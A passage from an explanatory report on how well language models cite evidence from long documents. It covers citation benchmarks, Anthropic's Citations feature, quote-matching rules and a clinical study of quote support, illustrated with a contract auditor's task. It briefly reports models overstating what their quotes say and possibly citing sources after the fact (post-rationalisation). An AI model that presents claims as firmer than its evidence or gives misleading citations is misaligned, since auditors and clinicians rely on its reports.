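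Buchmann and colleagues also tested whether weak evidence is a sign of a wrong answer. They ranked answers by how well the evidence supported them and checked whether the better answers came first. The better answers mostly came first for contracts and other tasks that depend on a single fact. For questions about scientific papers, which often have answers in several parts, the ranking was little better than chance. They read the 50 least supported answers that GPT-3.5 gave to those questions and found that many were correct, but that the evidence was insufficient in 46 cases. A failed check is therefore a more useful warning for a question about the length of a notice period than for one that asks for every ground for termination.

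### As the input grows

The supply contract is much longer than almost anything in these tests. Tang, Zhou and colleagues (2024) built *L-CiteEval* to measure the effect of length. The benchmark has eleven tasks with inputs of up to 48,000 tokens, and models cite numbered chunks of 128 or 256 tokens. A small model scores the citations instead of GPT-4o. It is trained to judge whether one text follows from another.

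To test the effect of length, the researchers padded the source text for one set of questions with other material to 8,000, 16,000 and 32,000 tokens. The questions and the evidence stayed the same, so any drop in the score comes from the padding. On questions that combine facts from several Wikipedia articles, Llama 3.1 8B scored about 20 points lower with the longest version than with the shortest. Llama 3.1 70B's score dropped a little, and GPT-4o's stayed fairly stable.

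The padding was easy to ignore because the researchers left out texts that shared many names with the question and its source. Irrelevant clauses in a contract are harder to ignore, because the word "notice" may appear in dozens of clauses, most of them about deliveries, price changes or insurance. GPT-4o's stability up to 32,000 tokens of unrelated text is therefore weak evidence of how it would cite from 300 pages of closely related text.

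Tang and colleagues also gave models only the 32 chunks that best matched the question. Citations improved considerably, and Llama 3.1 70B's citations matched or beat GPT-4o's, but answer quality declined slightly. LongCite had the same trade-off, with a larger decline in answer quality.

The researchers then examined whether models use the text they cite. Open models often answered about as well as commercial ones but cited much worse, and the researchers concluded that these models tend to answer from what they learned in training. Results on one of their tasks, in which the model has to find a sentence hidden in a long text, suggest another explanation. Qwen2-57B reproduced the sentence about as well as GPT-4o, with a word-overlap score of 91 to GPT-4o's 89, but its citation F1 was only 15, compared with 76 for GPT-4o. Qwen2-57B probably found the sentence in the text but could not give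 the right chunk number, so poor citations can come from a model that did use the document. It could also have learned the sentence in training, since the test is public.

The researchers also examined attention, the mechanism that determines how much each earlier token counts towards the next one, in two small open models. They checked which chunk received the most attention while the model was writing a citation. The number of correct citations rose and fell with the number of correct chunks that received attention, with a correlation above 0.7. This makes it less likely that the models were choosing citations at random, but it does not establish that the cited chunk shaped the claim. A model that looks up a source after settling on an answer would also attend to the right chunk.

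### One sentence or a paragraph

LongCite's researchers chose sentences partly because short spans are easy to check. In *Are Finer Citations Always Better?*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) examined how that choice affects the citations. They ran four open models, with 8 to 120 billion parameters, on the English questions in LongBench-Cite. They always gave the models the whole document, but varied the size of its numbered units, using 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 or 32 sentences.

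Larger units mean more cited text, so the researchers grouped claims by the number of sentences cited and compared unit sizes only within each group. The smallest available unit was not the best in any of the 16 combinations of model and group, and units of four or eight sentences did best in 12 of them. For Llama 3.3 70B, claims that cited 8 to 15 sentences had an F1 of 0.37 with single sentences and 0.67 with units of eight. The correctness of the answers hardly changed.

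Some of this gain is real. A sentence such as "It may do so on 60 days' notice" supports a claim about the supplier only if the citation also includes the sentence before it. A model that cites sentence by sentence can easily leave that earlier sentence out. LongCite's judge also had trouble with this kind of pronoun.

But the precision measure also favours large units. Suppose a model cites eight consecutive sentences and only one of them supports the claim. If each sentence is a separate citation, precision is 1/8. If the eight form one unit, precision is 1, although the auditor reads the same text. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this leniency, but reply that it cannot raise recall, which the judge scores on the joined text, and that recall fell at the coarsest setting in 14 of the 16 combinations. The drop in recall shows that very large units do harm, but not how much of the improvement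 at four or eight sentences comes from the lenient counting. LongCite avoids part of the problem by counting a range such as [6-8] as one citation.

The grouping also has a weakness, because the two sets of claims it compares may well differ in difficulty. Any claim that cites one unit of eight sentences falls into the group for 8 to 15 sentences, whereas a claim that cites single sentences falls into it only if the model picked at least eight, which it probably does for more complicated claims. Llama 3.3 70B had 1,077 claims in this group with units of eight and 339 with single sentences.

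The researchers did not measure how long people take to check each kind of citation. When citing individual sentences, the models in that group cited about nine separate sentences for each claim, and the judge found only 30% to 39% of them relevant. An auditor would have to check about nine places in the contract, about six of which would not matter. When the researchers labelled 200 claims themselves, they often had to read beyond the cited text if the units were one or two sentences long. With units of 16 or more sentences, most of the work was finding the relevant part. Software could reduce the need to search beyond short citations by displaying each cited sentence with its neighbours, without changing how the model cites.

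### Finding the right passage

In *Explicit Evidence Grounding via Structured Inline Citation Generation*, Yeginbergen, Wührl and colleagues (2026) asked models to follow each claim with the name of a document and an exact quote from it, rather than a passage number. They tested their method, FullCite, on two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Gemma 3 12B, with an average of two to five documents per question.

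They compared three ways of getting the quotes. The first relies on instructions alone. The second restricts the model while it writes, so that inside a quote it can produce only words that continue a passage in the named document. In the third, the model writes freely and software afterwards replaces a slightly inaccurate quote with the closest passage. Qwen3-8B's results on general-knowledge questions were:

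| Method | Right document (F1) | Right passage (F1) |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions only | 33.9 | 12.8 |
| Restricted while writing | 74.6 | 55.1 |
| Corrected afterwards | 81.0 | 61.9 |

In each row, the model did better at naming the document than at quoting the expected passage. On biomedical questions, correcting quotes afterwards brought the passage score to only 24.2, compared with 49.2 for documents. These scores measure overlap with one set of marked passages, so a quote from elsewhere counts as a miss even if it supports the claim equally well. When the researchers had GPT-5.4 judge whether the quotes supported the claims, it rated all three methods highly. The models may have found usable evidence more often than the table suggests.

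A second finding is more directly relevant to omissions. Each biomedical question came with five documents that experts had marked as relevant, yet 81.8% of the citations went to the first two, compared with the 40% expected from an even spread. If the same pattern held for a contract, an amendment on page 280 would probably be left out. The models also cited least on yes-or-no questions, such as the client's question about termination without notice.

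The most useful figures for current commercial models come from *ResearchQA* (Imran and Solanky, 2026), a benchmark from the company Khoj. Imran and Solanky asked eight models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7, the same 100 questions about scientific papers. Software then searched each paper for the quotes in the answers, after correcting for the broken words and stray hyphens left by extracting text from a PDF.

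Depending on the model, between 70.0% and 84.5% of the quotes appeared in the paper. Even at the highest rate, an answer with five quotes would contain at least one unmatched quote 57% of the time, if the failures were independent. Imran and Solanky count every unmatched quote as invented. Some may be light paraphrases, or faithful copies of text that the software had garbled, but the auditor still has to follow up each one. The strongest models had no clear advantage. Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller and faster model, had the highest rate at 84.5%, and GPT-5.4 reached 83.4%.

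Questions that combine evidence from distant sections of a paper were the hardest, with the share of quotes found ranging from 44% to 82%. The answers received average scores for factual accuracy between 4.7 and 5 out of 5. A Gemini model that was also one of the eight models tested gave those scores. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote the questions, and no human experts checked them or the expected answers.

The benchmark also includes questions with a false premise, such as one about the placebo group in a study that had none. Models scored between 48% and 87% on these, but a model gets full marks if all its quotes exist in the paper, even if it accepts the premise. The scores therefore mostly reflect how often models invented quotes.

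ResearchQA's software first searches the paper for relevant passages, so its results don't measure what a single long-context call can do alone. The papers are also much shorter than the supply contract.

### Above 100,000 tokens

The 120,000-word contract is about 160,000 tokens, too long for LongCite's 128,000-token window. Many current models could take it in one call, but a search found no tests of how well they cite from text of more than 100,000 tokens. LongBench-Cite includes 50 requests from LongBench-Chat with inputs of up to about 100,000 words or characters, but most are far shorter, and the published scores do not separate out the longest.

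The closest match is *MMLongCite* (2025), a benchmark of 2,280 questions with inputs of up to 128,000 tokens. The inputs include videos and documents supplied as images, and models cite an image, video frame or text passage by number. A separate group of questions has inputs of 64,000 to 128,000 tokens, so the benchmark can measure how citing changes in that range. A scanned contract would resemble the image documents, but a citation to an image leaves the auditor to find the relevant sentence in it.

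## Claude's Citations feature and quotes that cannot be invented

In Imran and Solanky's tests, between 15.5% and 30% of each model's quotes did not appear in the paper. Developers can prevent this by restricting the words a model may produce inside a quote, or by having the model give only a location and letting software copy the text. DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, used the first method in 2022. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, offers the second as a commercial feature.

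### GopherCite

*Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (Menick, Trebacz and colleagues, 2022) describes GopherCite, a version of DeepMind's language model Gopher that answers a question with a claim and one quote. It works from pages returned by Google Search or from a document the user supplies. The model writes the claim, the document's title and the quote in a fixed template with special markers around each part. Once it opens a quote, software restricts it to words that continue a passage in the supplied text. FullCite later used the same kind of restriction. The model still chooses where the quote starts and stops. Without the restriction, the largest model copied quotes perfectly about 75% of the time after a short round of training.

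Paid raters judged whether each answer was a sensible reply and whether the quote was enough to convince them that all of it was true. GopherCite passed both tests on 80% of 115 factual questions and on 67% of 121 questions that asked for an explanation. Models have improved a great deal since then. Before any of this training, Gopher passed on only 21% of the explanation questions when software forced its quotes to be exact. When software instead quoted the sentences most similar to Gopher's answer, it passed on 42%. The quotes were exact in both cases, so exactness did not ensure support. Some of the difference may come from the answers, because the raters judged answer and quote together.

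Menick and colleagues also warn that a supported claim can be false. On questions designed to draw out false answers, raters found 59% of GopherCite's answers sensible and supported, but only 22% true and informative. Asked what drinking Red Bull gives you, it answered "wings" and quoted a page about the company's slogan. The format encourages such answers because a page stating that Red Bull does not give people wings is hard to find. A true answer would have no quote to support it, like a "no" to the client's question about termination without notice. The researchers add that a model can cherry-pick its one quote, and that they did not try to ensure that the model based its claim on the quote.

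### From a reference to a quote

Anthropic launched Citations in January 2025 as an option in its API, the interface through which other companies' software sends requests to Claude. The idea was not new. Willison (2025), in *Anthropic’s new Citations API*, points to Matt Yeung's "Deterministic Quoting" of April 2024, in which software copies the quotes from the source so that the model cannot alter them. The current documentation, Anthropic's *Citations*, describes a procedure with four steps:

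1. A developer sends one or more documents with a question and switches citations on, either for all the documents or for none.
2. Software cuts plain text and PDF files into sentences. Developers who want other units can send their own blocks of text, which the software leaves as they are.
3. Claude receives the units and the question. It writes an answer that includes references to the units in a standard format.
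4. Software reads the references, copies out the text they point to and attaches it to the claim, along with its position in the document.

The documentation's example uses a document that reads "The grass is green. The sky is blue." and a question about the two colours. The response comes in pieces, one of which contains Claude's words "the grass is green" and a citation with the source sentence, the document's number and title, and the positions 0 and 20. The citation for the sky has the positions 20 and 36. Counting starts at zero, and the second number marks the place just after the quote, so the two spans do not overlap.

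For a PDF, the citation gives page numbers instead of character positions. The end number is again one past the quote's last page, so a quote from page 5 has start page 5 and end page 6. An auditor who doesn't know this may search page 6 needlessly. If the developer supplied the blocks, the citation gives block numbers. If each clause of the supply contract were one block, every citation would return a complete clause. Wang and colleagues' results suggest that larger units like these may also help the model choose its citations.

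Developers can add a title and background notes to a document, which Claude receives but cannot cite. A note such as "the customer is our client" could therefore influence an answer without appearing in its citations.

Willison tried the feature on his own review of AI developments in 2024 and asked for the top trends. Claude wrote that 18 organisations had models ranked above the original GPT-4, with 70 such models in total, and the citation contained both numbers. But the quoted text began "I'm relieved that this has changed completely", and a reader needs the sentence before it to know what "this" is. A quote about any one trend also cannot show whether these were the top trends.

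### What the guarantee covers

Anthropic stated in its documentation from the time of Claude 3.7 Sonnet that citations are "guaranteed to contain valid pointers to the provided documents". The current documentation omits that sentence but describes the same mechanism, in which Claude does not type the cited text and so cannot misquote it. For a plain text file, an auditor can confirm this without relying on Anthropic by extracting the characters between the citation's start and end positions and comparing them with the quote.

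The guarantee applies only to the text attached as a citation. Claude still writes the answer, including any words in quotation marks. For example, Claude could write that clause 14 requires "90 days' notice" and cite a sentence in which the period is 60 days. The answer would be wrong even though the software had worked correctly.

A valid pointer may also lead to the wrong sentence. If Claude cites sentence 213 when the evidence is in sentence 212, the software copies sentence 213 exactly. When a model types its own quotes and loses track of the source, a failed search for the quote can reveal the mistake. Citations prevents invented quotes, but it also removes this warning, because every quote it copies is in the source.

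Some claims may have no citation. The documentation explains how to extract particular facts from a document, one per line, each with a citation. Anthropic tells developers to check that every field has a value and at least one citation, because the API guarantees neither. If a prompt asks for only JSON, a standard format for structured data, the response may contain few or no citations. Software can flag a field that lacks a citation, but it can't detect in the same way that an answer left something out, such as the amendment on page 280.

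In its launch announcement, Anthropic (2025) says the references point to "the exact sentences and passages it uses to generate responses". The mechanism does not establish this claim about citation faithfulness, because the software would return the same valid citation if the model had reached its answer another way and then found a passage to support it (post-rationalisation).

In the announcement, Anthropic also reports that Citations outperforms most custom implementations and raises "recall accuracy" by up to 15%. According to the earlier documentation, Citations is significantly more likely than prompting alone to cite the most relevant quotes. These claims rest on Anthropic's own unpublished evaluations. Without the test questions or a definition of recall accuracy, readers cannot tell whether the 15% is in percentage points or a relative increase, or how far the typical gain falls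 below it.

The announcement also quotes a customer, Endex, which makes an AI agent for financial firms. Endex says that "source hallucinations and formatting issues" fell from 10% to 0%. That is roughly what one would expect when software copies the quotes, but it doesn't measure how many of those quotes supported their claims. Endex also reports 20% more references per response, which could mean better coverage or just more for an auditor to check.

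Copying quotes also saves money. When a model generates a fifty-word quote itself, the customer pays for all fifty words, but Anthropic does not charge output tokens for copied text. This also removes one reason to keep quotes short.

### Pages without text

The Citations feature can only cite text, so it cannot cite images or scanned PDF pages without extractable text. This matters for contracts, because signed amendments often exist only as scans. Suppose the amendment on page 280 of the supply contract is a scan and the other 299 pages are ordinary text. Even if Claude can read the scan, it cannot cite it. The auditor might then receive the correct 90-day period without a citation, or the outdated 60-day period with a valid one.

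Converting the scan to text beforehand solves this problem, but the quote is then exact only relative to the converted text. If the conversion misreads 90 as 80, the citation will reproduce the 80. Ordinary PDFs carry a smaller risk of the same error, since the software extracts their text before splitting it into sentences. The auditor should check important figures on the page itself.

### When the model types the quote

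The alternative is to ask a model to type its quotes and then search the source for them. This works with any model. An auditor has reason to look more closely at any quote the search doesn't find, but the number of such quotes depends heavily on what the software counts as a match.

An exact match requires every character to be the same, so a line break in the middle of a sentence can make it fail. A normalised match first removes differences that should not affect the meaning, such as extra spaces or the symbols that produce bold type. An elided quote leaves out words, usually with an ellipsis in their place. Software can split it at the gap and search for the parts separately. Models also join fragments without marking the gap, and the software then has to work out where each one ends.

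Anichkov, Vinogradov and colleagues (2026), in *TenetBench*, measured how much the choice of rule matters. They tested whether language models would help professionals breach their codes of ethics. A second model judged the answers, and for each breach of a prohibition it had to quote the offending part. The text it quoted from was another model's answer in Russian, so the error rates may not carry over to a long contract, but the types of error probably do. The researchers searched for 1,343 of these fragments:

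| Result of the search | Fragments | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Found word for word | 837 | 62.3% |
| Missed only because the judge left out formatting symbols | 288 | 21.4% |
| Shortened or reordered | 133 | 9.9% |
| Absent from the answer | 85 | 6.3% |

The strict rule rejects 506 fragments, but only 85 of them, about one in six, are absent from the answer. An auditor who checked every rejection would find that over half were caused by formatting symbols. If the software ignores formatting and also accepts partial matches, the share of fragments found rises to 93.7%, just below the 95% threshold the researchers had set in advance. The same lenient rule gives 95.1% on the part of the data they released, so whether the judge passes depends on the matching rule and the sample.

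The 288 formatting cases are clearly false alarms, but the 133 shortened or reordered fragments are harder to classify. Many may be harmless, but a shortened quote can also leave out the most important word, and the lenient rule counts all 133 as found.

### Joined fragments

In *GRACE*, Xu, Huo and colleagues (2026) divide matches into finer tiers. They built a set of 1,915 legal questions, with reasoning and answers, from Canadian federal statutes and wanted to discard any that relied on invented quotes. They told the answering model to copy the law character for character, but it often joined the opening words of a provision to the one subparagraph that applied, leaving out the text between them. That is a legitimate way to quote a statute, but a simple search for the whole string would flag the quote as invented.

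Suppose that a contract reads: "The supplier may terminate this agreement (a) on 60 days' notice or (b) immediately, if the customer is insolvent." The tiers would apply as follows:

| Tier | What the software accepts | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | Identical characters | "The supplier may terminate this agreement (a) on 60 days' notice" |
| Normalised | Differences in spacing, bold or italics | The same words, with "60 days" in bold |
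| Cleaned | Also differences in quotation marks, section notes or final punctuation | The same words, with a full stop at the end |
| Assembled | Separate fragments that each occur word for word | "The supplier may terminate this agreement … immediately, if the customer is insolvent" |
| Partial | At least half of the fragments | "The supplier may terminate this agreement … for any reason" |
| Unsupported | None of the above | "Either side can cancel with two months' warning" |

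Xu and colleagues removed every question with a quote in the last two tiers. They checked the quotes in the questions separately from those in the answers so they could trace a failure to the model responsible. Another model then assessed the reasoning in a sample of the remaining answers, because a real quote does not guarantee sound reasoning.

The assembled tier avoids many false alarms, but it can also accept a misleading quote. From the same sentence, a model could produce "The supplier may terminate this agreement … immediately", which omits the condition that the customer must be insolvent. A rule about order or distance would not catch the omission, because both fragments are in the contract, in the right order and only a few words apart.

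Measuring similarity does not solve the problem either. A quote that omits "not" from "The customer may not terminate this agreement before the third anniversary of the commencement date" keeps 14 of the 15 words but reverses the meaning. The fragments on either side of the missing word each match the source exactly, so software that treats the omission as a gap could place the quote in the assembled tier.

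Exact matching has a similar weakness at the ends of a quote. If a clause reads "Either party may terminate without notice if the other is insolvent", the words "Either party may terminate without notice" are an exact match, even though they omit the condition. Citations avoids all these cuts when it works with sentences, because it returns each cited sentence whole. Software that checks typed quotes can offer the same protection by displaying the full sentence around each match. The auditor could then accept exact and normalised matches as genuine quotes and read the assembled ones against the source. Neither display would show a condition in the following sentence, though.

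Xu and colleagues also trained a small model on their data and checked its quotes on 195 questions about statutes that were not in the training set. With the statute in the prompt, 68.9% of its 344 quotes matched the text exactly or differed only in spacing, and 80.2% matched when the software also allowed for reformatting and joined fragments. When the researchers withheld the statute, the model still produced 273 quotes. The software could not trace 83.2% of them, so string matching caught most of the invented quotes.

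But about 43 of those 273 quotes matched the wording of a statute the model had not received. It may have reproduced the text from its training data, repeated words from the question or used phrases common in legislation. An exact quote from a standard clause in the supply contract could likewise come from the training data.

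## Clinical answers with exact quotes and incomplete support

String matching can confirm that a quote is in the source, but someone still has to read the quote to see whether it covers the whole claim. In *Verifiable by Construction*, a study at Johns Hopkins University, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had fourteen language models answer medical questions and attach a quote to every claim. They measured separately whether the quotes were exact and whether they fully supported the claims. Claude Opus 5 attached an exact quote to 98.0% of its claims, but its quotes fully supported only 37.1% of the claims.

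The researchers had in mind a nurse or doctor who needs an answer during a consultation and has no time to open the guideline behind it. A quote is useful to that reader only if it is enough to support the answer on its own.

### One call over a few sections

The source texts were four US guidelines, on high blood pressure, cholesterol, diabetes and preventing cardiovascular disease. The researchers split them into sections and had GPT-4o mini write 222 questions, three for each of 74 subsections. In each set of three, one question asks for a fact, one describes a patient, and one asks how to discuss the subject with a patient. Two clinical professionals reviewed an earlier set of 135 questions written with the same prompts. One approved all 135, and the other approved 130 and suggested new wording for the other five.

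For each question, DeepSeek V4 Flash read short summaries of the sections and chose about four. In about 92% of cases, these included the section the question was based on. The researchers ran this selection once and gave all fourteen models the same text, so a poor search could not put one model at a disadvantage. Each model then wrote two or three sentences in a single call, with a short quote after each claim.

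The study therefore tests a single call over a few selected sections rather than whole guidelines. For the supply contract, this would be like giving the model clause 14, the amendment on page 280 and two other clauses. The study does not measure how much harder the task is when the model has to find those passages among 300 pages.

### The claim funnel

Zhang and colleagues pass every sentence of an answer through a series of checks, which they call the claim funnel:

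1. **Claim.** Software splits the answer into sentences, and a model keeps those that make a checkable clinical claim.
2. **Citation present.** The claim must have a citation. Each citation counts only for the nearest claim before it.
3. **Quote verbatim.** Software looks for the quote in the cited section and accepts exact matches, normalised matches and elided quotes whose fragments occur in the right order.
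4. **Partial support.** A model reads the question, the claim and its exact quotes, and decides whether the quotes support at least one point of the claim.
5. **Full support.** The same model decides whether they support every point.

Claude Opus 5 wrote 674 sentences, 658 of which made claims. Of these, 645 had an exact quote. The quotes supported at least part of 643 claims and all of 244, which is 37.1% of the 658. The table gives each stage as a share of all the model's claims:

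| Model | Claims | Citation present | Quote verbatim | At least partial support | Full support |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 568 | 100.0% | 99.1% | 98.9% | 78.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 536 | 99.8% | 98.3% | 98.3% | 75.6% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 658 | 98.0% | 98.0% | 97.7% | 37.1% |
| Kimi K3 | 661 | 98.5% | 97.9% | 97.3% | 33.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 345 | 74.8% | 56.5% | 47.0% | 24.9% |

GPT-5 mini had the highest rate of full support of all fourteen models. Claude Opus 5 and Kimi K3 did almost as well until the last stage, where they lost well over half of their claims. String matching alone would have shown hardly any difference between these models.

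Many of Claude Haiku 4.5's claims failed at an earlier stage of checking, because it often ended an answer with an uncited summary and only 69.0% of its quotes passed the text search. In Imran and Solanky's tests on scientific papers, the same model had the highest share of real quotes. The two studies used different documents, instructions and matching rules, so a model's results on one kind of document may not reliably predict its results on another.

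Some of the early losses result from the rule that a citation counts for only one claim. GPT-4.1 mini tended to put all its citations at the end of the answer, and only 49.6% of its claims counted as cited. If each citation could count for the five claims before it, that figure would be 86.3%. A person could probably match many of those quotes to the right claims, but would have to do so for every answer.

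How partial support is scored matters even more. LongCite's citation recall gives half a point to a partially supported statement. On that scale, Claude Opus 5 would score about 67% and GPT-5.4 about 87%, narrowing the gap from 38 points to 20. Half a point is reasonable for comparing models, but a nurse who needs all of a partially supported claim confirmed still has to open the guideline.

The published rates also come from the first of three runs. Claude Opus 5 reached 43.4% and 43.2% in the other two. Across all three runs, it averaged 41.2% and GPT-5.4 averaged 78.4%. The published 37.1% is therefore Claude Opus 5's lowest result, but using the averages hardly changes the gap between the two models.

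### A strict judge

DeepSeek V4 Flash also judged the support for each claim three times, and the researchers took the majority verdict. To check these verdicts, two of the researchers labelled 70 claims by hand without seeing them. One agreed with the model on 91% of the claims and the other on 89%, and they agreed with each other on 91%. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and is 1 when two raters always agree, was 0.86 between the model and the first researcher and 0.81 between the model and the second.

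In this sample, the model judge was stricter than the person in every disagreement, although model judges sometimes accept bad citations. Both people agreed with all 30 of its verdicts of full support. Of the 30 claims it had marked as partially supported, they judged four or five to be fully supported. This may be because the researchers had told it to choose the less generous verdict when it could not decide. If people would upgrade the same share of Claude Opus 5's partially supported claims, its rate of full support would rise from 37.1% to about 46%. This estimate is rough because it rests on 30 claims drawn from all the models.

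The researchers also tried two other judges. Among claims with an exact quote, DeepSeek V4 Flash rated 37.8% of Claude Opus 5's and 76.9% of GPT-5.4's as fully supported. The rates were 38.9% and 76.3% with GPT-5 mini, and 29.6% and 64.1% with Grok 4.3. The rates vary by judge, but GPT-5.4's is more than 30 percentage points higher with all three.

### What the quotes left out

One of Claude Opus 5's claims, about aspirin in pregnancy, makes four points: the patient should be counselled about low-dose aspirin, the dose is 81 mg a day, she should start "from 12 weeks' gestation", and the purpose is to reduce her risk of pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication that involves high blood pressure. The quote recommends counselling about "the benefits of low-dose (81 mg/day) aspirin" and gives the same purpose, but it does not mention when to start. It supports three of the four points, and the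 judge marked the claim as partially supported.

The starting week is also the detail a clinician would need to act on the recommendation. Slides from the American Heart Association give the recommendation in the same words, again without a starting week, so a longer quote from the same sentence would probably not have helped. The model would have needed a second quote from a passage that gives the week. Zhang and colleagues do not report whether the sections it had read contained such a passage.

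In another example, GLM-5.2's answer included doses for two statins and the claim that they can reduce LDL cholesterol by at least 50%. Its quote describes the reductions as "high-intensity" and recommends the two drugs for patients at high risk, but contains no doses or percentage. Cardiologists generally use "high-intensity" to mean a reduction of at least 50%, so a specialist could fill in the percentage from memory but would still need to check the doses.

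The researchers sorted the shortfalls into four types. Added up over all fourteen models, the counts are:

| Type | What the claim does | Example | Claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsupported addition | Adds a point that the quote does not mention | The quote gives a dose; the claim gives a dose and a starting week | 2,725 |
| Inflated strength | Makes a recommendation or finding firmer | "May consider" becomes "should" | 293 |
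| Inflated scope | Applies the quote's point to a wider group | Advice for patients with diabetes becomes advice for all patients | 115 |
| Association turned into cause | Presents a correlation as an effect | "Is associated with lower risk" becomes "lowers risk" | 12 |

Additions make up 87% of the total. The judge could record only one type per claim, and it recorded an overstatement when a claim both added a point and overstated another, so the low counts for the other three types are not due to additions taking priority. Contradictions were rarer still, with two among the 7,049 claims that had an exact quote.

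The additions range in importance from a harmless word of explanation to a new number or patient group, because the judge looked only at whether the quote covered the point. An auditor can find additions by listing the points in a claim and ticking off each one that appears in the quote. In the aspirin claim, only "12 weeks" would be left unticked.

It is easier to miss when a claim is stronger than its quote, because the two concern the same point and share most of their words. Claude Opus 5 made 40 such claims, the most of any model and about one in sixteen of its claims with an exact quote. In medicine, the difference between "may consider" and "should" can decide whether a patient receives a drug. Contract auditors have to watch for the same change, since a supplier who "may" replace faulty goods has no duty to do so.

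### Searching the same sections again

When a quote supports only part of a claim, the model may have invented the rest, or the support may be in text that it received but did not quote. Zhang and colleagues used a "recovery test" to distinguish the two. For each partially supported claim that contained an unsupported addition, they gave DeepSeek V4 Flash the claim, its question and every section the answering model had received. They asked DeepSeek to copy out passages that together supported the whole claim, or to report that there were none. Software then checked that the copied passages were in the guideline.

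For Claude Opus 5, the search returned real passages for 316 of 345 claims. Together with the 244 claims that already had full support, that makes 560 of 658, which raises its rate from 37.1% to 85.1%. GPT-5.4 rises from 75.6% to 92.7% and Kimi K3 from 33.1% to 88.4%. Claude Haiku 4.5 reaches only 38.6%, mainly because the test left out claims without an exact quote, and it had many of those.

The counts also give an idea of what an auditor can expect when a quote exists but does not fully support its claim:

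| Why the claim fell short | Claude Opus 5 | GPT-5.4 | Claude Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| It added a point, and the search found evidence | 316 | 92 | 47 |
| It added a point, and the search found no evidence | 29 | 6 | 7 |
| It overstated the quote (not searched) | 54 | 24 | 22 |
| The quote supported no part of it (not searched) | 2 | 0 | 33 |
| Total | 401 | 122 | 109 |

For Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.4, at least three-quarters of the failed checks failed because the quote was too narrow. The search found nothing for only 7% and 5% of them, respectively. Hirsch and colleagues found a similar pattern in deep-research reports, where most citation errors involved claims that the agent's own input supported. Claude Haiku 4.5's failures are more worrying, since nearly a third of its quotes in this group supported nothing in the claim.

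When a check fails on an answer from one of the stronger models, the auditor should therefore look in the rest of the cited section before rejecting the claim. Suppose an answer about the supply contract states that the supplier may terminate on 60 days' written notice, but the quote includes only the 60 days and not the requirement that notice be in writing. That requirement may well be in the next sentence of clause 14, or in a general clause on notices. A second model could search for it, as in the recovery test, and software could confirm that the passage exists. This adds a model call for each failed claim, and the auditor still has to read the passage.

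The recovery rates are less certain than the support rates. The text search guarantees that the recovered passages exist, but only DeepSeek V4 Flash judged whether they support the claims, and the researchers report no human check of its judgements. A model asked to find support may also accept a passage that it would have marked as partial support when judging. Hand-labelling a sample of recovered passages, as was done for the 70 original claims, would resolve much of this uncertainty.

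Human reviewers made a related distinction in *Agentic clinical reasoning over longitudinal myeloma records* (2026), a study of a system that answers questions about cancer patients from their medical records. They assessed the citations in 96 answers. If the cited documents did not fully support an answer, they checked whether the system had retrieved a relevant document without citing it. They then decided whether the main cause was that the system had not properly used a relevant document it retrieved, that it had not retrieved one, or that the information was missing from the record. The recovery test can detect only evidence that was in the model's input, so it cannot distinguish the last two causes.

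Zhang and colleagues conclude that many claims are grounded in the sections the models read. Their test shows that supporting text was available, but not that the models used it, since they may have learned these public guidelines in training. The search was also only for text that supports a claim, so the same kind of search could miss the amendment on page 280 of the contract.

### Longer claims and better instructions

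Longer claims contain more points, so their quotes have more to cover. Claude Opus 5's quotes fully supported 59.3% of its claims under 25 words, but only 28.1% of those with 35 words or more. For GPT-5.4, the rates were 81.0% and 72.1%. Claude Opus 5 also wrote more long claims than GPT-5.4 (335 compared with 154).

Even so, claim length explains only a small part of the difference between Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.4. Among claims with an exact quote, the quotes fully supported 37.8% of Claude Opus 5's claims and 76.9% of GPT-5.4's. If Claude Opus 5 had written the same mix of short and long claims as GPT-5.4 and kept its own rate for each length, its overall rate would have been about 45%.

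Claude Opus 5 attached an average of 1.6 quotes of 176 characters to each claim, or about 285 characters, while GPT-5.4 attached about 260. An auditor would have read slightly more text for each of Claude Opus 5's claims but confirmed half as many of them as of GPT-5.4's. The problem seems to be which words Claude Opus 5 quoted.

The prompt also affected how often quotes fully supported the claims. It originally asked for two or three short sentences and a "SHORT" verbatim quote, which may encourage a model to pack several details into each claim and support only one or two of them. The researchers reran all the models, changing the prompt only to ask for a passage that supports every point of the claim. Among claims with an exact quote, full support rose for every model, by 11.3 percentage points on average. As a share of all claims, full support rose from 37.1% to 54.0% for Claude Opus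 5 and from 75.6% to 88.2% for GPT-5.4.

Claude Opus 5's first run was low, so its gain is closer to 13 points when measured against the average of its three runs. GPT-4.1 mini's overall result fell from 13.2% to 8.3% because it cited fewer of its claims under the new prompt.

The quotes became 1.27 times as long across all the models. For a quote of 176 characters, this would add seven or eight words, or about two seconds of reading, which is little extra reading for anyone who would otherwise have to search the guideline. But with the new prompt, Claude Opus 5 was still far below the 85.1% from the recovery test, so instructions alone did not get it to quote most of the evidence it had been given.

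### A favourable test

Zhang and colleagues describe their setup as close to the best case. They wrote each question from a passage in the guidelines, so the guidelines always contained the answer. A model could do worse on real questions that the guidelines do not answer. The questions were also synthetic, although the researchers based the prompts on examples from clinicians.

DeepSeek V4 Flash's own results are harder to interpret because it was both one of the fourteen models tested and part of the evaluation. It selected the sections, identified which sentences were claims, judged the support and searched for missing evidence. The other judges' verdicts gave no sign that it favoured its own answers, but the researchers could not fully rule out an effect from the earlier stages.

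They also stress that a fully supported claim can be clinically wrong, for example if the guideline is out of date. One of their four guidelines dates from 2019. *When fluency outpaces provenance*, an article on health misinformation, describes this as a separate step for readers, who first check that a source exists and supports the claim, and then judge whether it is adequate for this patient and this decision. That judgment depends on the source's date, the kind of study behind it and the patients it covers, and a short quote may contain none of these.

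The funnel also does not measure omissions, so an answer that reported one of three relevant recommendations and quoted it in full would score 100%. With a limit of two or three sentences, some omissions are likely.

### When the model cites web pages and papers

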